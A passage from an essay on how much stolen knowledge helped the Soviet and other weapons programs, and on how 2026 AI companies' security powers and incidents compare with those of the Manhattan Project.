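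American scientists began arguing about Fuchs's contribution in 1952. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, discussed it in a secret memorandum. Hirsch and Mathews later obtained a censored version (*The H-Bomb*, 1990). Bethe wrote that by the end of 1950, calculations had shown that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He argued that if the Soviets had relied on Fuchs, they would have failed in the same way. Teller replied that the old and new designs were more alike than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on an idea that later proved crucial.

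Both men had a stake in the answer. Bethe's answer implied that J. Robert Oppenheimer had been sensible to resist Teller's early plans, while Teller's implied that Oppenheimer and others had wasted an American lead by opposing him.

Soviet documents support part of each argument. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) calls Fuchs's 1946 scheme the prototype for the later American design. Los Alamos built a test device based on the scheme, and preparing for that test helped Teller reach the two-stage principle. But Bethe was right that the overall design for which Fuchs had intended his scheme was a failure.

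The Soviets had the same scheme from 1948 but set it aside. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet designers thought a simpler method of ignition would do, so they kept Fuchs's more complicated version as a backup and never analyzed it. The stolen papers contained a crucial idea, but it was part of a design that did not work, and the designers did not see its value.

Few Soviet scientists were allowed to read the papers. Andrei Sakharov, who conceived the single-stage bomb in 1948, belonged to a group that at first had no access to them. In March 1949 the head of the weapons laboratory asked to show the group's leader stolen measurements of a fusion reaction. Officials refused to let "extra" people see the documents, but in late April they sent him the numbers without naming the source. An American journal had published similar data twelve days earlier.

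*Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) describes a 1996 conference where Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, showed sketches from the patent and said that Fuchs had supplied the crucial idea. Barkovsky's claim fits the documents, but it shows only that the idea reached Moscow. At the same conference, De Geer met Arnold Kramish, who had linked the US Atomic Energy Commission with the CIA. Kramish believed that intelligence he had passed to Ulam about Soviet experiments had inspired Ulam's part of the American breakthrough. This is one man's belief, reported decades later, but it suggests that ideas could travel in both directions.

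### Fallout and independent work

Hirsch and Mathews proposed another source for the Soviet discovery, the radioactive debris of the first American two-stage test in November 1952. Bethe told them that competent scientists could have worked out the essential principle from the debris, though he admitted he could not prove that Soviet scientists had.

A Soviet report declassified since then makes this unlikely. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the sampling of March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet study of such debris. An earlier attempt had caught a little material from the 1952 test, but only in March 1953. In 1954 aircraft flew about 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China to collect enough dust. The laboratory correctly concluded that the American bombs used fusion, but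 it judged them similar to the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which had only one stage. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after Soviet scientists had developed their own two-stage bomb, they remained unsure whether American bombs used the same principle.

The Soviets seem to have learned more from the size of an American explosion than from its debris. By early 1954 they had given up on the design Teller had once favored and were struggling to make the single-stage bomb more powerful. In January Sakharov and a colleague sketched a two-stage bomb but did not yet know how to make it work well. On 1 March the United States set off its largest explosion ever. According to Goncharov, this convinced the Soviet designers that an effective method existed and, by elimination, that it had to use two stages. They found the method in March and April, about three years after Teller and Ulam.

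Wellerstein and Geist conclude that espionage was not responsible for either Soviet hydrogen bomb. They argue, in part, that the Russian security services would by now have claimed credit to discredit Sakharov, who became a dissident. That argument is weak because Barkovsky had already claimed some credit in 1996. The technical documents are better evidence, and they favor independent discovery. Fuchs's papers probably led the Soviets to start serious work earlier, and may have given somebody an idea that he later remembered.

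Fallout may have helped Britain more. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the principle by analyzing debris from the Soviet test of November 1955. The Americans had given them the debris for a second opinion, while US law still barred them from sharing weapon designs. Britain's successful test two years after the Soviet one is consistent with this account, but Bethe was recalling a conversation from almost thirty years earlier.

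France took the longest to develop a hydrogen bomb. Pierre Billaud, a French weapons scientist, wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol found the right idea in 1967, but that it gained acceptance only after a British official hinted that it was correct. Bethe called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution". According to Chinese accounts, a team under the physicist Yu Min found the principle in late 1965. Both countries had known for more than a decade that a working design existed.

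### Conditions that favor secrecy

The risk that a secret leaks grows with the number of people who know it multiplied by the number of years it must last. If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of giving the secret away, the chance that n people keep it for t years is 0.9999 to the power n × t. Fifty people would have about a 98.5 percent chance of keeping it for three years. For 5,000 people, the chance would be only 22 percent over three years and 3 percent over seven. Real people vary widely in how likely they are to leak. One committed spy among a few theorists gave away the 1946 scheme, while thousands of people kept the F-117's shape from the public.

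A leak does harm only if it reaches a rival who understands it. Poor security can therefore look good when the enemy is inattentive, as Germany was, and a program's managers may not be able to tell it from good security. The Manhattan Project had to keep its secrets from the Axis for only about three years. The United States then revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb could work, by using the bomb.

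Secrecy doesn't help much when rivals can easily reach the same idea. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. Only one other physicist, Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea over the next five years. Once the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week, according to Ord. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep silent, but a bad cold delayed him. Joliot-Curie's team published that spring, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission.

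## How long stolen knowledge gave an advantage

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's results on the chain reaction were worth stealing in early 1939, but not after he published them that spring. A stolen secret generally stops helping the thief once the thief would have learned it anyway. Nobody can observe when that would have been, because the theft changed what happened. People may also mean different things by an advantage, such as finishing a weapon sooner, spending less on it, lowering the risk of failure, or finding a way to defeat the victim's weapon.

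### Four kinds of benefit

The time a state saved by spying is the gap between when it got a weapon and when it would have got one without spies. Historians usually know the first date. They can estimate the second by asking people who knew the program, looking at how long comparable programs took, or finding another route to the same weapon, such as the enriched uranium the Soviets produced from 1951. All three methods involve guessing what would have happened without spying.

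Soviet records of the benefits involve the same kind of guesswork. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development, kept records of what Western technology was worth to it. *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* (Weisskopf, 1985) reported that a KGB agent gave some of these documents to French intelligence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives many of the figures. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years and 35 million rubles in developing a new fighter radar. That estimate depended on a guess about how long the work would have taken without the documents, and Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings to make themselves look important. The department still thought the figures were conservative,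 but it also had a reason to prefer large ones because it was urging the West to protect its technology better.

A thief saves what it would have spent developing the design itself, minus the cost of stealing and adapting it. The owner's spending is easier to find, but it doesn't measure that saving. The Soviet commission recorded savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. It also reserved about half a billion rubles a year for buying Western equipment and documents, or 2.5 billion over five years if it spent the whole fund. The recorded savings understate the program's benefit, because they covered only some of the acquisitions and left out capital costs. Still, the comparison shows that collecting other countries' technology can be expensive.

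In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used reports that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989 to study how espionage affected the productivity gap between the two Germanys in each sector. They estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 50 percent would have been about 43 percent without the spies. This is better evidence than a manager's guess because it covers many sectors over twenty years. But the estimate still depends on an assumption about how those sectors would have developed without the reports, and it concerns industry in general, not weapons.

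A reduction in uncertainty is harder to measure, because there is no record of the mistakes that designers avoided. One sign of it is a change in their plans. The Soviet commission credited Western technology with redirecting about a hundred military projects a year and starting several hundred others on subjects its designers had not been considering. The CIA's 1999 damage assessment similarly concluded that espionage had let China "avoid less promising approaches" to nuclear weapon design. To estimate how many years this saved, an analyst would have to know which mistakes the designers would otherwise have made and how soon they would have noticed them.

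The last benefit is the ability to counter the victim's weapon, which doesn't require the thief to build a similar one. Analysts can estimate how much sooner a countermeasure was ready, or what the victim must spend to replace the weapon. The F-18 documents gave the Soviets this benefit too, by helping designers specify equipment to interfere with American fighters' radars. Weisskopf's newspaper report mistakenly attributed the five years and 35 million rubles to these countermeasures, but the Defense Department had tied the figures to the Soviets' own new radar.

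### Adolf Tolkachev's reports to the CIA

In the best-documented case of this kind, the United States stole the secrets. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) recounts the case from the CIA's files. Adolf Tolkachev was an electronics engineer at a Moscow radar institute who hated the Soviet system, partly because of what it had done to his wife's parents. In January 1977 he left a note in the car of an American at a gas station, who happened to be the CIA's Moscow chief. CIA headquarters suspected a KGB trap, much as Beria had suspected a British one, and no officer met Tolkachev until New Year's Day 1979.

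Tolkachev borrowed secret documents from his institute's library, took them home at lunchtime and photographed them with a camera clamped to a chair. In December 1979 the institute began holding borrowers' building passes until they returned their documents, so he could no longer take them home and had to photograph them in the men's toilet with miniature cameras. The institute dropped the rule about two months later, after women on the staff complained that it kept them from shopping during their lunch hour. In June 1980 Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film at one meeting.

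American engineers used the reports quickly. In May 1979 military representatives said the data had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". By December the Air Force had reversed its plans for an electronics package on one of its latest fighters. The Washington Post's *How a ‘billion dollar spy’ stole Soviet secrets* (2015) quotes military evaluations of the time saved on countermeasures, which was at least 18 months, and as much as five years for one system. It also cites a complete change of direction on a $70 million radar, which may be the same decision as the Air Force's reversal.

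When the CIA asked the Air Force for a rough dollar value of Tolkachev's intelligence, the Air Force put it "somewhere in the neighborhood of $2 billion" in research and development. *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic 2016), a review of David Hoffman's book on the case, dates this estimate to mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. The earlier date seems more likely, because The Washington Post reports that the Air Force answered before anyone had examined 179 rolls of film, apparently the June 1980 delivery. If so, the $2 billion covers only the beginning of Tolkachev's work.

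The figure is weak as accounting because the Air Force was pricing research that it had not carried out and might never have fully funded. The estimates of time have a better basis, because American analysts knew from earlier Soviet weapons how long they usually waited for such information. After reading Tolkachev's reports on surface-to-air missiles, CIA evaluators wrote in March 1980 that they had never had such detail on these systems "until years after they were actually deployed". No similar comparison is possible for the Soviet bomb project, because there was no earlier Soviet bomb built without spies.

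Tolkachev was almost certainly a real spy. His early information matched what the Americans had from photographs and intercepted messages, and the Soviet government announced that it had executed him. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was a KGB deception, partly because he worked too far from home to photograph documents there at lunchtime. Dujmovic replies that Hoffman, who lived in Moscow as a correspondent, shows that the trip was easy.

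The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed while training him for a post in Moscow, had almost certainly betrayed him. Tolkachev's information was still useful after his arrest because a radar keeps working the way a spy described it until its owner modifies or replaces it. In July 1980, CIA officials estimated that even if the KGB caught him, his information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years, the time the Soviets would need to design, test and deploy new technology. By that estimate, some of what he reported would still have been useful in 1993.

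A victim can replace a compromised weapon faster if it is willing to spend more. After the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976, Tolkachev heard on the radio that American specialists thought the Soviets would have to spend $3 billion re-equipping the aircraft. He cited the figure when he asked the CIA for more money, noting that he had reported on the new equipment too. A spy who stays in place can thus compromise an expensive replacement as well. The victim also needs to know what was stolen. Tolkachev asked the CIA for a poison pill partly so that the KGB could not make him reveal how much he had passed on.

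Dujmovic cites Hoffman's count that American fighters shot down 39 Soviet-built fighters without a loss in the 1991 war with Iraq, and 48 when air battles over the Balkans are included. Hoffman presents Tolkachev's reports as one cause among many. Better training and tactics might have produced the same result without the reports, so the count is weak evidence of their value.

### The cases compared

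The table uses the best-supported estimates for each case. "Delay before use" runs from the theft to the first result that outsiders can date.

| Case | What the thief took | Delay before use | Estimated benefit | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Implosion design; data on reactors and isotope separation | About 4 years, to the 1949 test | Probably one year saved, possibly two; fewer wrong turns | One or two years | High for the theft, moderate for the benefit |
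| W88 warhead | Some classified design information | At least 4 years, if the 1992–96 tests used it | "Probably accelerated" China's program; amount unknown | Unknown | Fairly high that China had the data, low for the benefit |
| Aircraft data | C-17 files, F-22 launcher photographs, F-35 test plan | Unknown | Perhaps better testing and fewer failed designs; no sound figure | Unknown; longest for countermeasures | High for the Su Bin thefts, low for the benefit |
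| Khan centrifuges | Centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers | Just over 2 years to first enrichment, by Khan's account | Probably some years; no sound figure | Possibly more than a decade | Fairly high for the theft, low for the benefit |
| Tolkachev | Documents on Soviet radars, missiles and aircraft electronics | Less than a year | 18 months to 5 years on countermeasures; about $2 billion | At least 8 to 10 years after discovery | High for the theft, moderate for the time, low for the money |

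Espionage may improve an aircraft without saving much time or money. James Anderson, a former Pentagon policy chief, says in The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* that espionage saved China time and money and made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be", but he gives no figures. Gilli and Gilli found little saving in time or money. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) considers it more interesting to ask whether China has caught up. That question is easier to answer, but the answer doesn't show how much the theft helped, since a country can also catch up through its own work.

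The Khan estimate depends on how hard centrifuges were to invent. Pakistan succeeded quickly, but other countries' experience suggests that the theft may have saved it less time than that speed implies. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly any state can now develop a basic machine without foreign help. More than a dozen countries have done so, according to MIT News' *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*.

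But Kemp also told MIT News that the technical barrier disappeared only slowly, during the 1970s and 1980s. Pakistan started in 1976, when designs and suppliers' names were more useful than they would have been ten years later. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that Khan's laboratory began publishing papers in 1987 about steel centrifuges, which were harder to build than its earlier aluminum ones. If the steel centrifuges drew on the German designs Khan had translated in 1974, the stolen designs were still useful more than a decade later.

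### What made an advantage large or lasting

The advantage a country gained from stolen knowledge depended partly on its own capacity to use it. Tolkachev's documents went to the United States, which already built advanced radars and had people who could check the material. A scientist writing for AFCEA, an American military electronics association, recalls that a team of experts had to vet it before defense planners could use it. Even the Americans struggled with the volume. In early 1980 officials estimated that the backlog would occupy three translators and eight clerks for seven or eight weeks, and a special task force kept exploiting his reports until about 1990.

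In East Germany, espionage brought larger gains in sectors that were already close to the West German level. But a very capable state might soon have found the answer without stealing it. Espionage therefore probably saves the most time for a state that can use a design but is still several years from inventing it. Libya could not use what it bought, while Soviet physicists in 1945 could probably have worked out what was in Fuchs's papers on their own within a few years.

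Copying can also leave a state less able to develop the next technology itself. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) examined Western technology that the Soviet Union had imported legally for its civilian economy. In the chemical industry, imports took an average of 6.7 years from the first contract inquiry to the start of production. Developing a technology at home took 15 years, though that figure extends past the start of production to the point where plants reached normal output. Importing saved years, but after two decades the industry still depended on foreign equipment. Engineers who had only studied a finished machine were often poorly prepared to improve it. Defense projects absorbed imports faster because officials gave them priority.

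The Soviet commission credited Western technology with shortening or eliminating phases of more than a thousand military research projects a year, in some cases by two or three years. Yet the U.S. Department of Defense found that the basic time for fielding advanced weapons "remains about the same". The Soviets may have used their gains to build more sophisticated weapons instead of finishing sooner, or research may not have been what held them up. The department thought they were strong in basic research but weak in designing, testing and integrating complicated systems. They also had to wait for plutonium before they could use the stolen implosion design. American firms, by contrast, already knew how to build countermeasures and mainly lacked facts about the Soviet radars, which Tolkachev supplied.

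A copied weapon loses value as the victim improves on the original. The Soviets found this when they copied a bomber that jets could soon shoot down. The Defense Department believed that smuggled equipment had helped cut the Western lead in microchips from ten years to four, but expected the gap to widen again because newer chips would take much longer to copy. The CIA found that imported technology was often obsolete by the time it had spread through Soviet civilian industry.

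Progress by the country that was spied on does not always shorten the advantage its rival gained. The United States had a hydrogen bomb by 1952, but the Soviet atomic bomb could still destroy a city. The advantage the Soviets gained from Klaus Fuchs lasted until they could have built an atomic bomb without him, whatever the Americans invented in the meantime.

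## How AI companies differ from government weapons programs

Spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project even though its security officers could open letters, tap telephones and have suspects drafted into the Army. A frontier AI developer has only the powers of an ordinary employer to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets, and needs the government for anything more. The table compares government weapons programs with AI companies in the United States.

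| Power | Weapons program | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Government background investigation | Private checks |
| Compartmentalization | By order | By choice, under pressure to move fast |
| Premises and travel | Isolated sites, mail censorship | Locked areas in city offices; no control over private travel |
| Counterintelligence | Army agents and the FBI, with wiretaps | Own investigators and computer logs; the FBI if it takes the case |
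| Penalties | From 1946, up to death or life imprisonment | Dismissal; in court, up to 10 years per count for theft of trade secrets and 15 for economic espionage |
| Foreign staff | Individual clearance | Ordinary hiring, unless the government intervenes |
| Customers | One government | The public |
| Funders | Congress, which knew little | Investors, whom a listed company must warn of risks |

The weapons programs' powers were weaker in practice than on paper. Mail censorship at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs, who worked there and drove to Santa Fe to pass information to his Soviet courier in person.

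### Hiring, foreign staff and turnover

Government investigators can check applicants against intelligence files that companies cannot see. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it vets its staff strictly. But in a filing before its shares began trading in November 2026, it told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would probably do so again (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned in the filing that states and competitors might pressure its employees.

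*AI Security Priorities*, a study by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, calls for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Government help with vetting would probably catch more impostors, but it would do less against someone like Fuchs, who used his own name and got in on the British government's assurance.

Nationality is also a poor way to screen employees. An American employer generally may not reject people for their national origin, and a company with a strict rule would lose some of its best researchers. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

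Staff turnover at AI companies has no close parallel in the Manhattan Project. An AI researcher can resign and join a competitor, and California law generally voids contracts that forbid this. Departing employees are not allowed to take files or reveal trade secrets, but they keep their skills and their memory of what worked. Several companies may therefore soon know the same method, and a foreign spy could get it from whichever has the weakest security.

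### What employees can see

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository. Five people familiar with the company told reporters that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) also reports the company's response that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case an employee could have learned a good deal about OpenAI's methods without having access to the weights.

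An AI company that gives staff broad access to a shared code repository resembles Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion, more than Oak Ridge, where workers adjusted dials without knowing why. The repository's size may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything useful in so much code, but AI agents can now do that searching.

OpenAI's managers accept the risk for the sake of speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Groves also put speed first when he cleared people with doubtful backgrounds. But he could order laboratories to work in separate compartments even when scientists complained that it slowed them down, and he did not have to worry that they would leave for a rival bomb project. OpenAI has started diverting some resources to security.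 In August, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

The companies have also begun to restrict access within their buildings. Constantin, relaying a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. At Meta, staff from outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers apply only during working hours, and a company cannot read its employees' private mail or stop them from meeting a foreign official at the weekend.

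### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

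Nobody has yet proved who put the recorder in the room. FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint, as described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), alleges that cameras showed him near the room on several days before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and allegedly found his wallet, identity card and a second recorder.

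Prosecutors have since alleged a foreign connection. According to AsiaOne, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with the engineer and wanted to hire him for an AI company about to start in Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi military official allegedly bought the plane tickets on which the engineer's wife and baby son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). In November, prosecutors said he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

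Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) notes that the defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. The allegations would explain why someone might want a recorder in that room, but they do not establish that the Saudi government ordered it. Prosecutors do not have to show that it did to prove the original charge.

The case shows what a company can do itself, although only the government could arrest anyone. OpenAI searched its rooms, reviewed its camera footage, reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the engineer. If the estimated installation date is right, its staff found the recorder within days.

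### Counterintelligence staff and security ratings

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks employment data, and adds that most of the salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000. The counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs and don't subtract people who left.

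The Manhattan Project had about one security agent for every 400 workers at its peak. At that ratio, the 56 people Anthropic hired over three years would be enough for a company of about 22,000, and Anthropic is almost certainly smaller. Some of the 56 came from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, in which they watch Anthropic's own staff. But the Manhattan Project's agents could tap a suspect's home telephone, while a company's investigators mostly see what an employee does at work.

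The companies have added staff but do not yet meet the standard needed against a determined state. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale developed by RAND, an American research institute. The scale rates how well a developer protects its model weights against hacking and physical theft. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

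The rating comes from two unnamed people, but better evidence supports it. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state-backed hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that her proposed remedies include isolating systems from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Both measures could slow the companies' work.

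### The theft at Google and its penalty

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. About three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began taking confidential files. Prosecutors said he took thousands of pages describing the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. Some of the files contained designs for Google's own chips. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he wanted to build a start-up in China.

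In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict a former Google engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors had shown links to Chinese companies, which are distinct from the Chinese state.

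Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

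A year in prison may not deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company. Chenguang Gong, who stole missile-detection technology developed for the US government, received 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to one count. Even the severe laws that protect nuclear secrets do not guarantee a long sentence. Wen Ho Lee, who copied American warhead simulation codes, served 278 days because prosecutors could not show that he had passed them on. In both Lee's case and Ding's, the government could prove that the defendant had taken files but could not prove a link to a foreign state.

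Economic espionage is hard to prosecute even when the accused company belongs to a foreign government. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The government can also punish a theft without having to convince a jury. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October.

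Google discovered the theft itself and reported it. Ding already had the files when prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, about two years after he began taking them. The authorities took much longer to identify most of the atomic spies.

### Customers and investors

A weapons laboratory's only customer is the government that owns it, whereas an AI company earns money by letting outsiders use its models. Users normally cannot download a closed model's weights, but a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, and The Next Web reports that the White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

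Groves hid the atomic bomb's cost from most of Congress, partly because he feared losing the funding. A company that sells shares to the public, however, has to describe its main risks, so Anthropic had to mention the false job applicants. Spies can read these filings too, but shareholders learn enough from them to ask questions that most of Congress could not ask in 1944.

AI companies may want less security than the country needs. Suppose that a theft would cost a company $5 billion in lost business and the country $50 billion, and that a $1 billion security measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the company $0.5 billion on average, so its shareholders would refuse to pay for it, but it would save the country $5 billion, so the government should want it. These figures are invented, but Gekker and colleagues see the same problem and recommend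 public money for protections that a company cannot justify commercially. The study discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and could profit from this advice, but the argument is still sound. A weapons program has less of this problem because the government both pays for the security and bears the loss.

### The government's measures in 2026

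On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models it had released that Tuesday. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

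The news agency AFP reported that the government had never before used export controls to get a leading AI model withdrawn. According to Antipov (2026), *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*, a Russian article that draws on AFP's report, the government first let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and agreed to admit customers only after the government had checked each one. Critics called this de facto licensing.

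The reason for the order is unclear. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. If so, the officials were more worried about misuse than theft. In *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, Zafar (2026) traces the restrictions to an earlier Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and says the company never received an explanation.

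The 2026 order was much cruder than the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress debated for ten months and which defined the information it made secret. The government issued the order without public debate and lifted it within three weeks. The order treated a foreign researcher at Anthropic like a customer abroad, while the Manhattan Project judged foreign scientists individually. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that other companies might face similar obligations if their foreign staff used a controlled model, even indirectly through internal software.

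The government and the companies have also together kept a secret from the public for months. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help to break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, but it is not clear that all of them paused. This account comes from a 6 December Axios article, reproduced in full in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026).

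Early in December the NSA publicly urged organizations to replace vulnerable encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat. Mehta writes that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. Axios's account fits the companies' statement better, since it says that they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

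The episode has more in common with Leo Szilard's attempt to persuade fellow physicists not to publish than with the legal category of Restricted Data. The government asked for silence, and three competitors complied. Their silence is impressive, but it shows only that the news did not reach the public, because a foreign intelligence service that had learned of the work would have kept quiet too. Every rival also learned from the warning that AI could find such weaknesses, which may have been the most valuable part of the secret. The NSA could hardly have avoided revealing this, since people had to know that their encryption was at risk before they would replace it.

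According to Axios, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. If so, the leading companies already work under more government control than the public can see, although the government does not own them.

### The dispute over the comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons critiques nuclear comparisons in AI policy. She says that writers have discussed the general merits of these comparisons at length but have paid too little attention to who controls the technology, how safety works, and what calling AI a new Manhattan Project implies. She grants that the comparison is useful on the question of control, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that may eventually harm millions.

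A nuclear weapon, however, kills within half an hour of a launch order, while an AI model does damage later, when some of its many users put it to malicious use. Gibbons cites two other critics who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general-purpose tool to the public. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A commission's 2024 call to Congress for a Manhattan Project-like race conflicts with that aim.

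The comparison persists partly because people use it to argue for different policies. Officials use it to argue for tight control. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the abilities of the most powerful models to digital nuclear weapons and said strict control was needed because rivals might steal American work and use it against the United States. Supporters of international rules use the comparison to argue for inspections, or for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

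For espionage, the comparison works well for attackers but badly for defenders. A state that believes AI will decide its future has as much reason to recruit an engineer as Stalin had to recruit a physicist. Gibbons's point about public release matters most for defenders, because AI companies have to guard their models while selling access to the public, which no weapons laboratory ever had to do with its designs.

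### Where companies are better placed than Los Alamos

Los Alamos had to let its physicists understand the bomb because they were designing it, but an AI company can let its staff use a model without letting them copy the weights. Gekker and colleagues recommend going further, with tamper-resistant hardware that would hold the weights and chips that protect them while the model runs. Their experts ranked both among the top ten priorities.

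Computers also record what people do. The Army could not know which facts Theodore Hall wrote down before he went on leave. A company can log every large download and every attempt to open a restricted file, and set alerts for unusual ones. These records help only if someone acts on them, and Ding took files for a long time before Google caught him.

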